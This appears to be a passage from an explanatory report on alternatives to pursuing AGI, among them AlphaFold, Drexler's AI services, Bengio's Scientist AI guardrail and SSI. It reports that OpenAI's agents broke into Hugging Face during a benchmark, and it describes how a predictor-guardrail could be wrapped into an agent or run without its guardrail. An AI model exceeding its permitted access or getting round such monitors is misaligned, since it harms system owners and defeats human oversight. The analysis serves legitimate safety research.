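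Adopting specific goals would change what a laboratory does more than adopting a general one, because human benefit, the one general goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would accept, is already the stated purpose of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and both build frontier models.

This proposal is strongest on governance, because the people affected would have a say before anyone built anything. It is weakest on funding, because its proponents don't control the computing power they want to distribute. The proposal cites a US programme that gives researchers access to public computing resources, but describes parity with industry as only an aspiration.

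### Systems for one domain

A laboratory could also build specialised systems for a single field. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 (2020) takes a protein's amino acid sequence and searches databases for related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such clues, produces three-dimensional coordinates and estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold 3 (2024) also covers DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules.

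Improving AlphaFold makes it better at predicting molecules, but no closer to being able to run a company or hack into its computers. Developers therefore still have an incentive to make such systems more capable, but in a much narrower domain. Biology has its own dangers, and outside rules mostly apply late in the process. For example, AlphaFold did not need a regulator's approval, though a drug designed with it does.

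AlphaFold also had unusual advantages. Scientists had spent decades determining protein structures in the laboratory and sharing them, and a regular contest scored predictions against structures that contestants hadn't seen. Most problems in education or social care have no comparable data or test. AlphaFold also came from a laboratory that aimed at AGI and had Google's money behind it. So although it shows that a specialised system can be enormously useful, it doesn't show that a laboratory could have funded the work without promising something bigger.

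### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people could get the benefits they expect from AGI without building a single general agent.

In his alternative, *comprehensive AI services*, many separate systems would each do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing an engine part. One service would develop new ones. If a hospital wanted a system to schedule operations, AI tools would gather the data, train a model and test it, and people would decide whether to use it. The collection would be general, because it could produce a system for almost any task, but no single system would need to be. AI could speed up AI research in the same way, without any system rewriting itself.

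Drexler wants AI services that eventually outperform people at everything, so his proposal doesn't weaken the pressure to build more capable AI, but it does limit how much any one system decides for itself. Regulators could in principle permit medical services and forbid a service that designs viruses. The service that develops new services would be much harder to regulate, because it could produce the forbidden ones.

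People have long disagreed about whether such services could compete with agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents tend to beat tools, because a system that acts by itself doesn't have to wait for people and can choose what to learn next.

By 2026 the systems AI companies were building partly matched Drexler's proposal. The agents that Chen and colleagues used for alignment research had a narrow target and at most 48 hours, much like one of his services, but they all ran on the same general model. Giving an agent a limited task also doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will be limited. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be completing only a cybersecurity benchmark.

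### Scientist AI and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that understands the world but has no goal of changing it. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop this "Scientist AI". It is different from the "AI Scientists" in ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), which design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to plan the next ones.

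In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would be intelligent but have no goals and do nothing except give probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It would average over all of them, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well, instead of relying only on the best one.

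Averaging matters most when Scientist AI acts as a guardrail, checking the actions another AI system proposes. Suppose the chance that an action causes serious harm is 0.1% under one theory, which has 90% of the weight, and 30% under a rival theory, which has the other 10%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, even though it would pass under the more likely theory alone.

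In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how they would keep an AI system from acquiring goals during training. They would label the training data to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. They would also never reward an answer for its effects on the world.

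They then argue that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because that system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster required 12 particular answers to be wrong, and each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance of all 12 being wrong would be one in a trillion. If the errors had a common cause, the chance could be far higher. The proof also depends on assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous systems are, and it doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. Much of the argument depends on the labelling step, which doesn't yet have a finished algorithm.

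LawZero has no working product. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini.

Scientist AI would have no goals, but it would still need to be capable. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, and that he hopes to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of frontier models. LawZero would then have to keep up with the frontier, as Anthropic says of itself. Bengio and his colleagues argue that more computing power should make Scientist AI both safer and more accurate, whereas it tends to make agents more dangerous. If they are right, the need to keep up would be much less worrying, but nobody has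 tested the claim at scale.

Outsiders have some influence over LawZero through its funding. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, and its advisers and directors include two former prime ministers. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* quotes LawZero as saying it is a nonprofit so that it is "insulated from market and government pressures". Insulation from government is harder to claim now that two governments fund so much of its work. But public funding at least gives elected politicians a reason to ask what LawZero is building, and few of them can ask that of a private company.

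The sum is small for the industry, less than two days of Anthropic's revenue. A guardrail could still sell without being as popular as a chatbot, provided it rarely interrupts harmless work. If an agent takes 200 steps to finish a task and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps, the agent has only a 13% chance of finishing without a false alarm, compared with 98% if the guardrail wrongly blocks 0.01%. Checking each step also costs money, especially if the guardrail is as large as the agent.

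### Superintelligence with an adjective

Two companies have kept the goal of superintelligence and attached a condition to it.

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. On its website, the company says it has "one goal and one product" and will advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. It has published almost nothing about how it will do this. Sutskever says its research concentrates on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

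SSI tries to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing until it has built superintelligence. This answers Leike's complaint that products pushed safety aside at OpenAI, but it doesn't change the race for capability. SSI hasn't said how it would measure safety and capability or who would check, so it is unclear whether its plan to keep safety "ahead" would constrain it.

SSI has already kept to its plan longer than OpenAI kept to a similar one. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reported in July that SSI was worth about $32 billion with no product or public demonstration. Nvidia had just agreed to invest and to supply chips that should increase SSI's computing power tenfold. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product, and that one expected a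 first model within days, though Sutskever hadn't commented.

Globes also reported speculation that the model can update its own weights as it reads. If so, safety testing would become harder, because people would be using a slightly different model from the one evaluators had approved a week earlier.

SSI gives governance no early role. Nvidia, a chip supplier, invested only after getting what the companies called rare access to SSI's research, which the public can't see.

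Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, announced in November 2025 that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence", shortly after a new agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to pursue AGI independently. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI and said Microsoft would build very advanced AI that stays under human control, works on particular problems and has limited autonomy. His examples were medicine, clean energy and AI companions that help people learn and work.

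Suleyman described purposes and limits, not a new way of training models. The limits on autonomy are a real difference from an unrestricted AGI goal, if Microsoft keeps to them, but Microsoft would also set them and decide when a system had reached them. A companion that can help anyone with almost anything has to be a general system, so the new name changes little in that respect. Microsoft can compete whatever Suleyman's team builds, because it already has software customers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and can go on selling general models.

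The *Statement on Superintelligence* would bar both companies from taking the final step until its conditions were met. It would not restrict AlphaFold or assistive technology.

### Modest goals and general models

A laboratory with a modest goal may still end up with a general system, because general models now do so much specialised work. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system had solved about 85% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, compared with 20% for doctors who worked without books or colleagues. Microsoft called this a step towards "medical superintelligence". The best version ran on o3, a general model from OpenAI, which simulated a panel of doctors who suggested tests and challenged one another. Even Bengio and his colleagues planned, as a first step, to adapt an existing frontier model into their guardrail.

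Cost is one reason to train a general model instead of separate specialised systems. Suppose a specialised system costs 50 units to build, while a general model costs 1,000 to train and 5 to adapt to each field. Separate systems are cheaper for ten fields (500 against 1,050), but the general model is cheaper for 30 (1,150 against 1,500). The general model becomes cheaper at 23 fields.

A laboratory that works in only one field would do better to rent someone else's general model. It could then keep its modest goal, but its fees would help pay for the next frontier model.

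Laboratories also have practical reasons to broaden a specialised system. A medical system is more useful if it can read doctors' notes, talk to patients in their own language, follow new research and write software to analyse scans. Each addition is sensible, and together they produce a system that can do much of what a general model does.

How far this will go depends partly on what intelligence is. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that realists tend to favour unified, general-purpose models, while pluralists prefer specialised ones and expect different designs to suit different problems. AlphaFold is evidence for the pluralist view, since a chatbot can run it as a tool but can't replace it. In medicine and software, recent results seem to favour the realist view.

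### Breadth and autonomy as choices

A laboratory can choose separately how much knowledge to build into its system and how much to let it do on its own. A self-driving car acts on its own but has little knowledge beyond driving, whereas the proposed Scientist AI would have knowledge of nearly everything but only answer questions. Most fears about losing control concern systems that combine broad knowledge with autonomy.

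Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to restrict an AI system. Its makers can train it on one field, or train a small specialised model on the outputs of a general one. They can let it control only the equipment it needs, such as the robots in a drug laboratory. They can also keep it from planning far ahead. A company that rents a general model for medical use can also make some of these choices, by withholding internet access or letting the model suggest treatments but not order them.

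Limiting autonomy is a good answer to the claim that modest goals inevitably lead to AGI. General knowledge may be hard to avoid, but developers don't have to give a model access to a bank account. However, autonomy is valuable, so customers will ask for it and rivals will offer it. LawZero faces the same pressure. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of Scientist AI as a direction of LawZero's current research. LawZero would put the ability to act in separate code that people can inspect, and the guardrail could block each action. This is safer than hiding goals inside a neural network, but the safety proof covers the predictor and not the agent around it.

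Other people can also undo the choice. Bengio and his colleagues warn that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. A short program could do this without a new model. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI refuse dangerous requests, supported by security measures and law. This guardrail works only while the developer controls how people run the system, because anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without it.
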